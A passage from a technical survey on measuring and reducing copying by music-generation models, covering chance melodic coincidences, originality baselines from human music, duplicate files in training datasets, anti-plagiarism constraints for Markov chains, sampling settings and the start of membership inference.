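Real melodies match more often than this because their intervals aren't independent. After four notes of a rising scale, the fifth is easy to guess. The key also limits what can follow. In a major scale, a melody that has climbed three whole tones in a row must rise a semitone next if it keeps climbing by step. Suppose that once one interval matches, each later interval matches with probability 0.3 instead of 0.15. The expected number of twelve-note matches then rises from 0.0009 to about 0.9. Because the result is so sensitive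 to this assumption, we can't use the calculation to set a threshold for copying.

The expected number of chance matches also varies widely between patterns, which the average doesn't show. If a fifth of all intervals are repeated notes, a pattern of the same note five times in a row has about 1,600 expected chance matches. A pattern of four unusual leaps, each making up 1% of the intervals, has 0.01 expected matches.

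### Writing the same tune independently

People sometimes write similar melodies without copying, and defendants in copyright cases often claim to have done so. Frieler and Riedemann (2009), in *Is incidental re-creation likely to happen in pop music?*, tested how plausible this is. They asked people to invent short, catchy pop melodies over a backing track with a very common chord sequence (I–VI–IV–V). Collins (2024), in *The Rarity of Musical Audio Signals*, notes that some of the melodies overlapped. The shared backing track made coincidences more likely than they would be between two arbitrary songs, but many professional songwriters also work with the same few chords.

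Published songs overlap too. Frieler and Müllensiefen (2020), in *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie*, describe a study in which a collection of pop melodies consisted entirely of short snippets that occur in many other songs. This was especially true when they compared only intervals and ignored rhythm. A model's output could therefore score 100% on a measure of shared short interval patterns and still be as original as an ordinary pop song.

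A project called All the Music took the argument about coincidence much further. Damien Riehl, a lawyer and musician, and Noah Rubin, a programmer, wrote software to generate every possible melody within certain limits and save each one as a MIDI file. All the Music's *FAQs* explain that one set contains every twelve-note melody on the eight pitches of a major octave:

8¹² = 68,719,476,736 melodies

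The program wrote 300,000 melodies a second, according to Freethink's *This algorithm just generated 68 billion unique melodies*, so 68 billion would take less than three days. The project has since added minor and chromatic melodies, bringing the total to 471 billion, according to Damien Riehl's *471 billion melodies*. Riehl and Rubin released their rights in all of them to the public. They argue that the supply of melodies is finite, so songwriters will inevitably write the same ones by accident, and that nobody can prove they never heard a particular song.

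The catalogue doesn't help an auditor because every melody within its limits exactly matches one of its files and so has an originality score of zero. Its size also weakens the argument that coincidences are inevitable. If all 68.7 billion melodies were equally likely, a new one would have about a 1 in 69,000 chance of matching any of a million existing songs. Coincidences are more common than that because songwriters use some melodies far more than others.

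Collins criticizes the project's model of melody as too simple because it ignores rhythm and any pitches between the piano keys, though All the Music now has a set that includes rhythm. With two octaves of pitches, a symbol for a rest and sixteen time steps, there are 25¹⁶ possible melodies, or about 2 × 10²². Riehl and Rubin's program would need about 2.5 billion years to write them. But Collins points out that listeners' preferences restrict the range of melodies that composers use in practice. The number of possible melodies therefore doesn't determine how often real ones coincide, and an auditor has to measure that in real music.

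### The originality report

In *A Good Algorithm Does Not Steal* (2021), Yin, Reuben and colleagues proposed the originality report, which uses a baseline from human music to describe how original the pieces of a style are and to show whether a model's output is original enough. Developers can also use the baseline to decide when to stop training. The group's longer 2022 paper added a second corpus and a second similarity measure.

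The first corpus consisted of the 71 string quartet movements described earlier, all fast first movements. Yin and colleagues used the cardinality score to compare the fifty held-out 16-beat excerpts with the other 64 movements.

The mean originality was 0.699 (95% confidence interval 0.672 to 0.725), so on average an excerpt shared about 30% of its notes with its closest match. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which involves drawing many new samples from the fifty scores, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the mean varies.

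The researchers then tested Music Transformer and a second model, MAIA Markov, both trained on the 64 movements. MAIA Markov generates each beat based on what came before and copies the repetition structure of existing pieces. Each model generated 30 pieces, which they cut into overlapping excerpts of 8 and 16 beats.

For the 16-beat excerpts, MAIA Markov's mean originality stayed inside the human interval throughout the pieces, while Music Transformer's was entirely below it. Both models scored lower on the 8-beat excerpts, but those scores aren't comparable with a 16-beat baseline.

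Yin and colleagues also printed typical examples of the worst copying:

| Model | Originality | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA Markov | 42.9% | Beethoven, Op. 18 No. 6, four bars |
| Music Transformer, checkpoint 3 | 48.8% | Mozart, K. 173, four bars |
| Music Transformer, checkpoint 15 | 9.9% | Beethoven, Op. 18 No. 1, two bars |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A developer would normally use checkpoint 3, because it had the lowest prediction error on validation data. Checkpoint 15 was saved much later, after the model had begun to overfit, meaning that it kept fitting its training pieces more closely while its predictions for new ones got worse.

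The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the mean, not the spread of individual scores, so it can't show whether a single excerpt is suspicious. An interval this wide from fifty scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the least original of fifty human excerpts would score about 0.48. Music Transformer's 48.8% example is therefore about as original as the least original human excerpt, and MAIA Markov's 42.9% example is slightly less original. The 9.9% example is far below the human range. It covers only two bars, which lowers the score somewhat, but about 90% of its notes coincide with Beethoven's.

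The interval is also probably too narrow, because the fifty excerpts come from only seven movements. Excerpts from the same movement tend to resemble one another, so the fifty provide less information than fifty independent excerpts would.

### How originality changed during training

Yin and colleagues saved ten checkpoints during training, generated 30 excerpts with each and scored their originality. Mean originality fell until checkpoint 3 and then stayed about level. The lowest score at each checkpoint was well below the human interval.

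They report that the mean stayed largely within the human interval during this test. That is hard to reconcile with their first result, in which the output of checkpoint 3 was entirely below that interval. The comparison for the lowest scores is also unfair, since the lowest of 30 scores will nearly always be below the average, for humans as well as models. A better comparison would be between the model's lowest score and the lowest from an equal number of human excerpts.

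The scores stayed level after checkpoint 3, but what the model copied changed. The early matches were mostly the runs of repeated notes described above. In the later output, Yin and colleagues found that the model copied more distinctive passages note for note. The cardinality score counts both kinds of match equally.

They scored the model against the seven held-out movements as well as the 64 training movements. A model can match music it has never seen only by coincidence or through material common to the style, so a much closer match to the training pieces is evidence of copying. For a fair comparison, though, the two sets should be the same size.

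### The same test on piano performances

The second corpus was MAESTRO, a collection of 1,276 performances by professional pianists. Yin and colleagues compared 50 eight-second excerpts from 314 held-out performances with the 962 performances in the training set. The pianists' timing is uneven, so the researchers used three-note fingerprints instead of the cardinality score.

Mean originality in the MAESTRO piano music was 0.562, with an interval from 0.546 to 0.579, which is the baseline for models trained on that corpus. This figure can't be compared directly with the one for the quartets, because both the corpus and the measure had changed. The originality of the published version of Music Transformer was again entirely below the baseline, despite the larger corpus.

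One of the paper's authors co-founded a company called Music Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and declares an interest in MAIA Markov's performance, but the researchers made their data and code available, so others can check the comparison. Both models are old. Music Transformer dates from 2018, and the quartet version learned from only 64 movements, so its score is weak evidence about current models trained on tens of thousands of hours of music. Researchers can still use the method on any model whose training corpus is available.

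### Programs that copy on purpose

A model's overlap score is easier to interpret next to the scores of human pieces, which involve no copying by a model, and the scores of known copies. *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (Wang, Min and Xia, 2024) includes both reference points in its test of a system that writes complete pop songs.

The system trained on 90% of POP909, a collection of 909 pop songs, and Wang and colleagues kept the rest for testing. They cut each generated melody into two-bar segments and compared every segment x with every two-bar segment x′ in the training set, in all twelve keys:

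similarity = 2 × (notes in both segments) / (notes in x + notes in x′)

Two notes match if they start at the same time and have the same pitch, ignoring octave. A segment's score is its highest similarity to any training segment, and the distribution of these scores is the "degree of copying."

Wang and colleagues wrote two programs as examples of copying. The first builds a melody from training bars, each taken from a different place. The second makes altered copies of training melodies by using a neural network to convert them into lists of numbers, adding random noise and converting them back. Counting matching notes can miss indirect copying, so the researchers also compared melodies using these lists, with separate scores for pitch and rhythm.

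| Source of the melodies | Matching notes | Pitch similarity from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out songs | 0.657 | 0.864 |
| First copying program | 0.711 | 0.862 |
| Second copying program | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Whole-song system | 0.653 | 0.874 |

The system scored slightly lower for matching notes than the held-out songs did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that its risk of copying is very low.

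The copying programs show that this conclusion is too strong. Every bar from the first program is an exact copy, yet the program scores only 0.054 higher than the held-out songs. The standard deviation is about 0.115 for both, so the two distributions overlap heavily. If both follow bell curves, a segment from the copying program would score higher than one from a held-out song only about 63% of the time.

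The length of the segments explains much of this. The test compares two bars at a time, but the first program takes neighbouring bars from different places, so a training segment that matches one bar matches the other only by coincidence. With one-bar segments, the program would have scored 1. Segments inside a longer copied passage would score 1 on the two-bar test, so the test is better at finding copied phrases than copied bars.

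The network's pitch score separates the second copying program from the held-out songs, but it puts the first program slightly below them. On this score, the whole-song system is about a quarter of the way from the held-out songs to the second program. That difference is small, but the network's score gives less clear support than the count of matching notes for the claim that the system copies no more than human songwriters do.

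As with n-grams, averages can hide rare copies, so the highest-scoring segments for the system, the held-out songs and the copying programs would be more informative.

### Counting high scores among held-out tunes

Another approach is to choose a similarity threshold and compare how many generated and held-out pieces exceed it. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* did this for a version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B adapted to write and edit Irish tunes. The researchers trained it on 214,122 tunes and held out others for comparison.

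The researchers counted pieces whose longest common subsequence with a training tune gave a similarity above 0.8. They compared durations, any chords, and pitches relative to the tonic, so a copy in another key would still match. Among the human tunes that the model hadn't trained on, 27.6% of the traditional melodies exceeded the threshold, as did 15.6% of the tunes with chords.

The researchers tested the model at seven stages, such as writing a melody, adding chords and moving the result to another key. At every stage, fewer model outputs than corresponding human tunes exceeded the threshold. One of the seven distributions, for adding chords, differed from the human one with a p-value of 0.0072. Multiplying this by seven to allow for the number of tests gives 0.0504, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

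The researchers say that this result doesn't prove the model memorized nothing. The human rate is so high that a model could copy substantially and still score below it. If a model copied 20% of its melodies exactly and made the other 80% completely new, it would score 20%, below the human 27.6%. To find this kind of copying, an auditor could also compare the human and model rates at thresholds such as 0.95, where matches between independent tunes should be much rarer.

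An auditor can also use the baseline to set the threshold. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, an audit of an audio model, generated 497 pieces from the settings of tracks that the model hadn't trained on. It set the threshold at the 25th-highest similarity score, so that 5% of these pieces were flagged, and applied the same threshold to pieces generated from the settings of training tracks. If the model doesn't copy, about 5% of those pieces should exceed the threshold too. Setting thresholds this way gives every similarity measure the same rate of false alarms, which makes scores from different measures easier to compare.

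Cover versions can provide a reference point for obvious similarity. *YuE* (2025) compared an audio model's output with its training examples and found much lower similarity than between pairs of cover songs. This rules out frequent wholesale copying, but a song can contain a copied phrase and still be much less similar to its source than a cover version would be.

### Giving more weight to rare patterns

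A baseline corrects for the total amount of overlap but not for how distinctive the shared material is. One solution is to weight each pattern by its rarity:

I(m) = log₂(N / Nₘ)

The information content of a pattern m is log₂(N/Nₘ) bits, where N is the number of pieces in the corpus and Nₘ is the number that contain m. A pattern that occurs in half of all pieces has one bit, and each halving of its frequency adds another.

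Frieler and Müllensiefen propose using the average information content of a melody's parts to estimate how individual it is. They intended this to help courts decide whether a melody deserves protection, but an auditor can also use information content to compare matches. Suppose one generated melody shares ten patterns with a training song, and each pattern occurs in a quarter of the corpus. Each then carries two bits of information, for a total of 20. Another melody shares only three patterns with a training song, but each occurs in one piece out of 16,384 and so carries 14 bits, for a total of 42. The second match ranks higher by total information, even though it has fewer shared patterns.

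The effect would be modest for "The Mal's Copporim," the generated folk tune discussed earlier. Its rising scale occurs in nine of the 23,636 training tunes and gets a weight of 11.4 bits, while the bar found in only one tune gets 14.5. A musician would probably see a greater difference, because the scale is also familiar from music outside this corpus. Rarity depends on which music the auditor counts, so a separate, broader collection may give better weights than the training corpus.

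The total isn't the probability of a coincidence, because neighbouring patterns share most of their notes and adding up their bits counts the same information several times. It is better to use the total to rank matches, and to calculate it for held-out pieces too as a baseline for the weighted score.

Yin and colleagues suggest a similar weighting for their fingerprints. Their score counts all codes equally, although common codes reflect the style of a corpus and rare ones distinguish one piece from another. With weighting, the originality score might have fallen after checkpoint 3, reflecting the model's shift from repeated notes to distinctive passages.

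### Duplicates and cover versions

A baseline makes human music look less original than it is if the training corpus contains other versions of the held-out pieces, as with the folk tunes that have several titles.

Choi and colleagues measured how common duplicates are in the Lakh MIDI Dataset. Its 178,561 files have no exact duplicates, but two files count as different even if only the title or an instrument differs. A check for identical musical content found 26,167 files to remove. Using two neural networks with a strict threshold, Choi and colleagues found 38,134, or 21.4% of the dataset, and a looser threshold raised this to 68,075.

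One of the researchers listened to the matches for 100 randomly chosen files. At the looser threshold, 72.9% were real duplicates and 20.2% were unrelated. At the strict threshold, only 2.2% were unrelated. The strict count is therefore fairly reliable for the files it includes, though it misses many others.

Most studies that train on this dataset don't explain how they divided it, and some divided it at random. The 38,134 files in the strict count are the extra copies in 20,797 groups of duplicates, so 58,931 files, or 33% of the dataset, have at least one duplicate. If a developer randomly assigns 90% of the files to training, each held-out file in a group has at least a 90% chance of having a duplicate in the training set, so about 30% of all held-out files would have one.

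Duplicates could reverse the result of an audit. Suppose that independent pieces have a mean originality of 0.70, but the 30% of held-out files with duplicates score 0.05. The baseline would then fall to about 0.50, and a model that copied three in every ten excerpts and was as original as a human composer in the rest would appear normal.

The problem also affects listening tests in which a model continues the opening of a held-out piece. If the training data included another copy of that piece, the model may reproduce the original continuation, and listeners would then be rating the original composer's work.

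Different arrangements of a song can share its whole melody, so removing near-identical files doesn't remove all the overlap. Choi and colleagues call such arrangements soft duplicates and had trouble detecting them. MAESTRO avoids the problem by putting all performances of a piece in the same split. Wang and colleagues state that none of their held-out songs has a cover version in the training set.

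Titles can help to group versions of a song, but they are unreliable. Choi and colleagues found identical music under different song names, partly because of labelling errors and partly because some songs have different titles in different countries. Traditional tunes may also have several sets of words. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star," "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" and the alphabet song share a melody, so splitting the data by title could put one in the training set and another in the held-out set.

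Grouping pieces by similarity catches these cases, but it also limits how much overlap can be measured between human pieces. Under Fathi's rule for grouping folk tunes, no held-out tune can share half of its patterns with a training tune, even if folk musicians often borrow that much. A model that borrows as much as the musicians do would then appear to copy too much.

The right rule for grouping pieces depends on what the auditor wants to measure. To measure how often people write similar music independently, the auditor should group all known versions of a song, since a cover isn't an independent composition. To measure how much musicians in a tradition normally borrow, the auditor should group duplicate files but leave reworked tunes separate. When it isn't clear which versions are related, the auditor can calculate the baseline with both a strict and a loose rule to see how much the result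 depends on the grouping.

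## Why models copy and what reduces it

Copying is easiest to explain in a Markov chain, because the chain stores only a table of which notes followed which. A chain of order k takes the last k notes (the context), finds every place in the training corpus where they occur in that order, and picks one of the notes that came next. If only one note ever followed that context, the chain always copies it.

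The first two phrases of the "Ode to Joy" make a very small corpus:

E E F G G F E D C C D E E D D

E E F G G F E D C C D E D C C

Suppose a program gives the chain the opening notes, as many as its order requires, and extends them to fifteen notes:

| Order | Different contexts | Contexts with more than one continuation | Chance of an exact copy of either phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 77,000 |
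| 2 | 11 | 3 | 21% |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 100% |

At order 1, an E can lead to another E, an F or a D. At order 3, only C–D–E has more than one possible next note, because the two phrases diverge there, so the chain always returns one phrase or the other.

A longer piece delays this effect only slightly. Bach's first violin partita has 1,910 notes and uses 33 pitches, according to *Maximum entropy models capture melodic styles*. Those pitches can form 1,089 pairs but 35,937 triples, so the partita can contain at most about 5% of the possible triples. For a Bach prelude of 549 notes, *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* reports that an order-4 model has 1,261 contexts and 2,129 continuations, an average of 1.7 continuations per context.

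In 1957, Frederick Brooks and three colleagues built Markov chains of increasing order from 37 hymn tunes. At the highest orders, the output tended to repeat the hymns.

Low-order Markov chains avoid copying but imitate style badly. In *Assisted music creation with Flow Machines*, Pachet, Roy and Carré (2020) criticize the *Illiac Suite*, a 1956 computer composition that used first-order chains, for this poor imitation. Their project tried to imitate style as well as high-order chains do, without copying.

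### Two ways to avoid long contexts

A variable-order chain changes the length of its context from note to note. *Maximum entropy models capture melodic styles* tested a version that uses the longest context with more than three different continuations. If each context has four equally likely continuations, the chance of following the source for ten more notes is less than one in a million.

The second approach is a maximum entropy model, which gives a score to each pitch and to each pair of pitches up to K places apart. The probability of a melody s₁, …, s_N is:

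P(s₁, …, s_N) ∝ exp[ Σ h(sᵢ) + Σ Jₖ(sᵢ, sᵢ₊ₖ) ], for every position i and every distance k from 1 to K

Here h is the score for a single pitch and Jₖ is the score for two pitches k places apart. Training adjusts the scores until generated melodies contain each pair about as often as the corpus does. With 33 pitches and K = 10, the model has 10,890 pair scores, while a complete table for an order-10 chain would have about 5 × 10¹⁶ entries. The model therefore can't store a long phrase as a single entry, although many pair scores together can still favour a particular phrase.

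The researchers generated 100 sequences of 5,000 notes with each model and measured the longest run of notes shared with the source. With fixed-order chains, this length grew rapidly with the order until the output copied the source outright. With the variable-order chain, it soon stopped growing because long contexts rarely have enough continuations to be used. With the maximum entropy model, it grew roughly in proportion to K, so a user can adjust the amount of borrowing by changing K.

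To check how much of the style was lost, the researchers calculated how many bits a compression program needs to describe the generated melody using passages from the source. Fewer bits mean a closer resemblance. They also recorded the average length of the matching passages and calculated both figures for other pieces by Bach. Only the maximum entropy model came close to Bach's other pieces on both measures. Melodies from each kind of Markov chain either resembled the partita too little or borrowed passages that were too long. All these melodies were pitches without rhythm, so the result may not hold for complete music.

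### The MaxOrder constraint

Papadopoulos, Roy and Pachet (2014) point out in *Avoiding Plagiarism in Markov Sequence Generation* that the order of a Markov chain does not limit how much it copies. An order-2 chain chooses each note based on only the previous two, but it can still reproduce all fifteen notes of an "Ode to Joy" phrase. Their MaxOrder constraint therefore sets a separate limit on the length of any copied run.

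The program first lists the forbidden sequences, which are all the runs in the corpus one note longer than the limit. It then builds an automaton, which follows rules to move from one state to another as it reads each note. The state records how much of a forbidden sequence the latest notes match. With a limit of eight notes, E–E–F–G–G–F–E–D–C is forbidden. After E–E–F–G, the automaton is four notes into that sequence, and another G takes it to five. A note that doesn't fit sends it back to a shorter match, and a ninth matching note makes it reject the melody.

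Checking only the next note isn't enough. If an order-2 chain begins E–E–F, the next five notes have to be G–G–F–E–D. A C would then complete the forbidden run, and a D would lead to a dead end, because nothing in the corpus follows D–D. The F, six notes earlier, had already made failure unavoidable, so the program has to find and remove such choices in advance.

These are the results for all the fifteen-note melodies that begin with E–E and that an order-2 chain can write from the two phrases:

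| Longest copied run allowed | Melodies left |
|---|---|
| No limit | 14, including both original phrases |
| 8 notes | 5 |
| 7 notes | 0 |

Four of the five melodies left at a limit of eight never reach G, the highest note of the original. A strict limit on a small corpus can therefore remove much of the style along with the copying, or leave nothing to generate. A larger corpus has more ways to depart from a passage, so a strict limit should do less harm.

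Building the automaton takes time proportional to the size of the corpus. Removing choices that cannot lead to a complete melody takes time proportional to the length of the melody multiplied by the size of the automaton. The 2014 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on text. A later chapter, *Generating non-plagiaristic Markov sequences with max order Sampling* (Papadopoulos, Pachet and Roy, 2016), describes an automaton that represents every sequence the chain can generate without a forbidden run, and explains how to sample from it. The original publication gave only pseudocode, so Aamir and Bodily (2022) wrote a working version, and their new results confirmed that the method prevents the copying it targets.

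Neural models rarely come with a guarantee of this kind. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) states that its models, which were trained on the Lakh MIDI Dataset, provide no technical guarantees against plagiarism. A developer could use the same automaton alongside a Transformer to block the last note of each forbidden run. But a Transformer's predictions depend on the whole history, not on a short context from a finite table, so the program couldn't work out every dead end in advance.

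### Exact sampling with a variable context

Combining MaxOrder with a variable-order chain is harder, because the program has to determine which context the chain will use at each future step. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) solves this by tracking only the contexts that occur in the corpus and pairing each with a state of the automaton.

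Pachet's example uses numbers instead of notes. After 0–1, the corpus continues with 2 ten times and with 3 eleven times. The user wants the number after that to be 4. The corpus always continues 1–2 with 4, but it continues 1–3 with 4 only once in eleven times:

weight of 2 = 10/21 × 1 = 10/21

weight of 3 = 11/21 × 1/11 = 1/21

The program should therefore choose 2 ten times out of eleven. If it only removed impossible choices, it would choose 2 less than half the time, because 4 can follow either number. If it used only the last number to predict what comes next, it would choose 3 about 99% of the time, because the sequence 3–4 is very common elsewhere in the corpus.

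The same calculation also affects copying. If a note leads into a long passage with only one continuation, few of the melodies that continue from it are allowed. An exact method makes that note less likely before any copying begins, whereas a simple filter allows copying up to the limit and then stops it.

Pachet also discusses a simpler rule from the Continuator, an interactive system that improvises with a musician. When a context has only one continuation, the system uses a shorter context instead. This directly addresses the cause of copying in Markov chains, but it can fail when the corpus contains two slightly different versions of a tune. In the "Ode to Joy" corpus, C–D–E has two continuations, so the rule allows it, although both lead to the end of a copied phrase.

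### Penalties instead of bans

*Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* replaces the ban with a penalty. If P₀(x) is the original probability of a continuation x, and R(x) measures how much of a list of target patterns it completes, the new probability is:

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(β · R(x))

A negative β makes the patterns less likely. Suppose a note has a probability of 0.9 and completes a target pattern with β · R = −1.5. Its weight falls to 0.9 × e^−1.5 ≈ 0.20, while the other notes keep their total weight of 0.1, so its new probability is about 0.67. The chain can still produce the pattern when the alternatives are much less likely.

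The experiments penalized patterns that the chain had already repeated often in its own output. In 4,096-note continuations of two Bach pieces, the penalty cut the share of eight-note patterns that repeated earlier ones from 14% to 6.4%. Local style changed little, as the share of two- and three-note patterns that occur in the source fell from 95.6% to 93.7%. The longest repeated run fell only from 16 notes to 12.5 on average, so a penalty limits repetition much less reliably than a ban.

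These figures don't measure copying from the corpus. But the method accepts any list of patterns, so a developer could list distinctive passages from the training pieces as targets and leave out common cadences.

### Motifs that repeat within a piece

The cause of copying is harder to find in neural networks, because they don't store their training data in a table of contexts. *Why Do Music Models Plagiarize?* (Inaba and Inui, 2025) proposes that Transformers overfit motifs, short patterns that recur within a piece. If so, a model can copy motifs without overfitting the whole corpus.

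A model could plausibly memorize a motif because it repeats within a piece. If a motif occurs twenty times in a piece, thirty passes through the corpus train the model on it 600 times, compared with thirty times for a passage that occurs once. The average error on held-out pieces may still be falling, because one motif is a tiny part of the data, so a developer who relies on that average to decide when to stop training wouldn't notice the memorization.

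Inaba and Inui tested the hypothesis in two ways. They first looked at how well the model predicts motifs, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ ]

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct note in position i, and n is the number of notes. If every correct note has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.9 it is 1.11. The motifs that recurred most often had lower perplexity. Inaba and Inui then measured the originality of generated samples and found that these motifs were also more likely to reappear in the samples.

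A motif's reappearance in a new piece is better evidence of memorization than a model's success at predicting its repeats within a piece. A model can predict the fifth occurrence of a motif by copying the fourth, as Fathi's folk-tune models did, without having stored anything during training. Reappearance in a new piece rules out that explanation if the motif wasn't in the prompt. But a motif that recurs often in one piece may also be a stock phrase. To separate memorization from the use of stock phrases, an auditor could compare motifs that are equally common across the corpus but differ in how often they repeat within a piece.

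Inaba and Inui also tried three remedies, which they describe as preliminary: label smoothing, transposition and top-k sampling.

Training normally pushes the probability of the correct note towards 1, but label smoothing sets a lower target. With smoothing of 0.1 and 128 possible pitches, the target is about 0.9, and the other pitches share the rest. Even if a model fits a fifteen-note phrase perfectly, random sampling from the first note then reproduces the rest of the phrase only 23% of the time. However, smoothing also gives some probability to notes that sound wrong. If the user lowers the sampling temperature to 0.5 to get rid of those notes, the chance of a complete copy rises to 99.9%.

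Transposing the training pieces spreads each motif over several keys. If a program chooses one of twelve keys at random on every pass, the model trains on a given motif in a given key one-twelfth as often. But the intervals are the same in every key, and a model that has learned them can still copy the motif, so any test of whether transposition reduces copying has to compare intervals. Transposition does little harm to the style of folk melodies, though it removes a composer's preference for certain keys and can produce passages that are awkward to play on a particular instrument.

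### Sampling settings

Top-k sampling chooses only among the k most probable notes. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour the notes that were already likely.

Suppose a model gives the next note of a memorized phrase a probability of 0.6 and gives four other notes 0.1 each. These are the chances that it continues the phrase for fourteen notes:

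| Sampling method | Probability of each memorized note | Chance of copying all fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.08% |
| All notes, temperature 0.5 | 0.90 | 23% |
| All notes, temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.0001% |
| Top three notes, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 1.8% |
| Most probable note only | 1.00 | 100% |

When a model has memorized a passage, top-k sampling makes copying more likely than sampling from all the notes, because it removes alternatives to the memorized note. It reduces copying only compared with greedy decoding or a smaller k. It mainly improves quality, by preventing very unlikely notes.

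A high temperature almost eliminates exact copies in this example, but it also replaces 62% of the notes with less likely ones. It also leads to less likely notes in passages the model hasn't memorized, so the whole piece becomes less coherent. Since sampling settings can change the copying rate by a factor of hundreds, an audit should use the settings that users will have.

### Small corpora

A model with many parameters can fit a small corpus closely. Fathi's folk-tune model had about 2.5 million parameters and 729 training tunes from the Nottingham collection, which is more than six parameters per token. It began to overfit within a few dozen passes through the data, so he transposed the tunes at random during training. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* similarly reports that memorization in audio diffusion models grows as training sets shrink.

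A larger corpus doesn't always solve the problem, as Yin and colleagues found with their piano performances.

Developers can also stop training earlier or use a smaller model. In *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM*, the share of songs counted as memorized rose sharply late in training, and the version that stored each bar in fewer numbers produced no memorized songs. Stopping early can hurt quality, though. The long runs of repeated notes that Yin and colleagues criticized came from a model at the usual stopping point.

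### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller or more specialized collection. It could increase copying for the same reason that a small corpus does, particularly if a musician fine-tunes a large model on a few dozen pieces. The available evidence comes from a much larger collection. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* fine-tuned a model on 214,122 Irish tunes, almost 300 times as many as in Fathi's Nottingham training set. The model's output was very close to a training tune less often than held-out human tunes were.

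In 1,750 attempts, the original model produced usable ABC notation 1,234 times, and the fine-tuned model did so every time. The experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed the rate of copying, because it compared the fine-tuned model's tunes with human tunes, not with the original model's.

### Duplicated files

A model trains more often on a piece that has duplicates in the dataset, just as it trains more often on a motif that repeats within a piece. The groups of duplicates that Choi and colleagues identified in the Lakh MIDI Dataset contain 2.8 files on average, so a model trains on a song in one of these groups almost three times as often as on a song with one file. They left the effect on trained models to future work.

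*Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026) tests part of that effect. Suppose a collection contains two versions of one composition, A1 and A2, and an unrelated piece, B. The researchers train one model with A1 and another without it, keeping B in both training sets, and measure how well each predicts A2. If the model trained with A1 does better, the improvement comes from exposure to the same composition. They found that the size of the effect depends on the type of model.

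This evidence is about prediction, and a model can predict a piece better without reproducing it. Even so, removing duplicates is one of the least harmful ways to reduce copying, because it removes hardly any musical variety. XMIDI's developers find duplicates by comparing file contents and harmony, while Aria-MIDI's developers use metadata about the composition. Metadata can match even two very different performances of a work, provided the labels are right.

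A possible drawback of training on only one version of each tune is that popular tunes lose some of their influence. In a folk collection, the number of versions may reflect how often musicians play a tune, and the model would not learn this.

### Prompts that quote a piece

A prompt can lead to copying in two ways. If the model has memorized a piece, the opening notes may be enough to make it reproduce the rest, as E–E–F is for the order-3 chain. The model may also repeat the prompt.

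Fathi found that his folk-tune models with a 96-token history learned this second kind of copying suddenly, and at different times depending on the random starting point. Two models with the same design and data may therefore respond differently to the same prompt, so an auditor should test the exact model users will have.

Hiding the older part of the history prevents a model from copying it, but how much this increases prediction error depends on the music. Increasing the history from 6 to 336 tokens reduced prediction error by 71% for folk tunes, but only by 18% for classical scores and 9% for piano performances. For the scores and performances, most of the improvement came within the first 96 tokens, so a developer could shorten the history to that length with little increase in error. For folk tunes, shortening the history would remove much of the repetition that makes them sound like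 folk tunes. A shorter history also wouldn't affect passages that the model had memorized during training.

A tight space between existing bars also encourages copying. MIDI-GPT produced fewer near-duplicates when it had more bars to fill.

### When a filter leaves altered copies

A filter that blocks long exact copies doesn't remove a memorized passage from the model. If the filter allows eight copied notes in a row and blocks the ninth, the program has to choose a different ninth note, but the model may then return to the passage.

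A Markov chain can't easily return to the passage it was copying after a note is changed. Every context that includes the changed note has to occur somewhere in the corpus, so the chain usually continues from a different passage. A Transformer takes many earlier notes into account, so one unexpected note may hardly affect its predictions. It could return to the original passage after every change and produce a copy with one wrong note in every nine, which the filter would let through.

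*Maximum entropy models capture melodic styles* shows how naturally a generator can produce such near-copies. The researchers counted generated patterns that differ by one note from a pattern in the source and treated them as a sign of innovation. They listened to hundreds of these and judged the great majority to be sensible alternatives to the originals. "Innovation" is a fair description for a pattern of four or five notes, but most musicians would call a thirty-note passage with one changed note a copy.

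A filter that lists only the original pitches also misses copies transposed to another key. Comparing intervals instead catches these copies but blocks more stock phrases, because a phrase then counts as a match in any key.

An auditor can check whether a filter only disguises copying by generating music with and without it, then measuring both sets with a method that tolerates changes, such as local alignment for single melodies or Ji and colleagues' SSIMuse for polyphony. If exact matches disappear but the number of close matches stays the same, the filter has altered the copies without making the music more original. Removing duplicates from the training data should reduce both kinds of match, because it weakens the model's memorization of the duplicated pieces.

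## Testing whether a piece was in the training data

Comparing outputs with the corpus finds only the copies that a model produces during the audit, and whether it produces one can depend on the request. The audio model in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, which generates single instrumental parts, reproduced a recording from its training set. When the researchers repeated the request with the same inputs, the recording came back in all eight attempts, but it came back in none of eight when they left out the accompaniment.

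Rare copies are also easy to miss. If random sampling completes a memorized phrase only 0.08% of the time, as in the earlier example with a probability of 0.6 per note, a hundred samples would all miss it 92% of the time. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample. A program can feed the phrase to the model, record the probability of each correct note and multiply them, which gives the 0.08% in a single pass. If the developer transposed the corpus, the program should repeat this in all twelve keys.

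Greedy decoding can miss copies that random sampling would produce fairly often. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a passage of text in which one correct token was only the model's second choice. Greedy decoding took the first choice and never returned to the passage, but random sampling among the 40 most probable tokens had a 16.2% chance of producing it in full. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) therefore measures the log-probability of the true continuation, both with the opening alone and with the surrounding text added.

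### Membership inference

Membership inference uses the same probabilities to estimate whether a piece was in the training corpus. The simplest test calculates the model's average prediction error, or loss, on a piece of T tokens:

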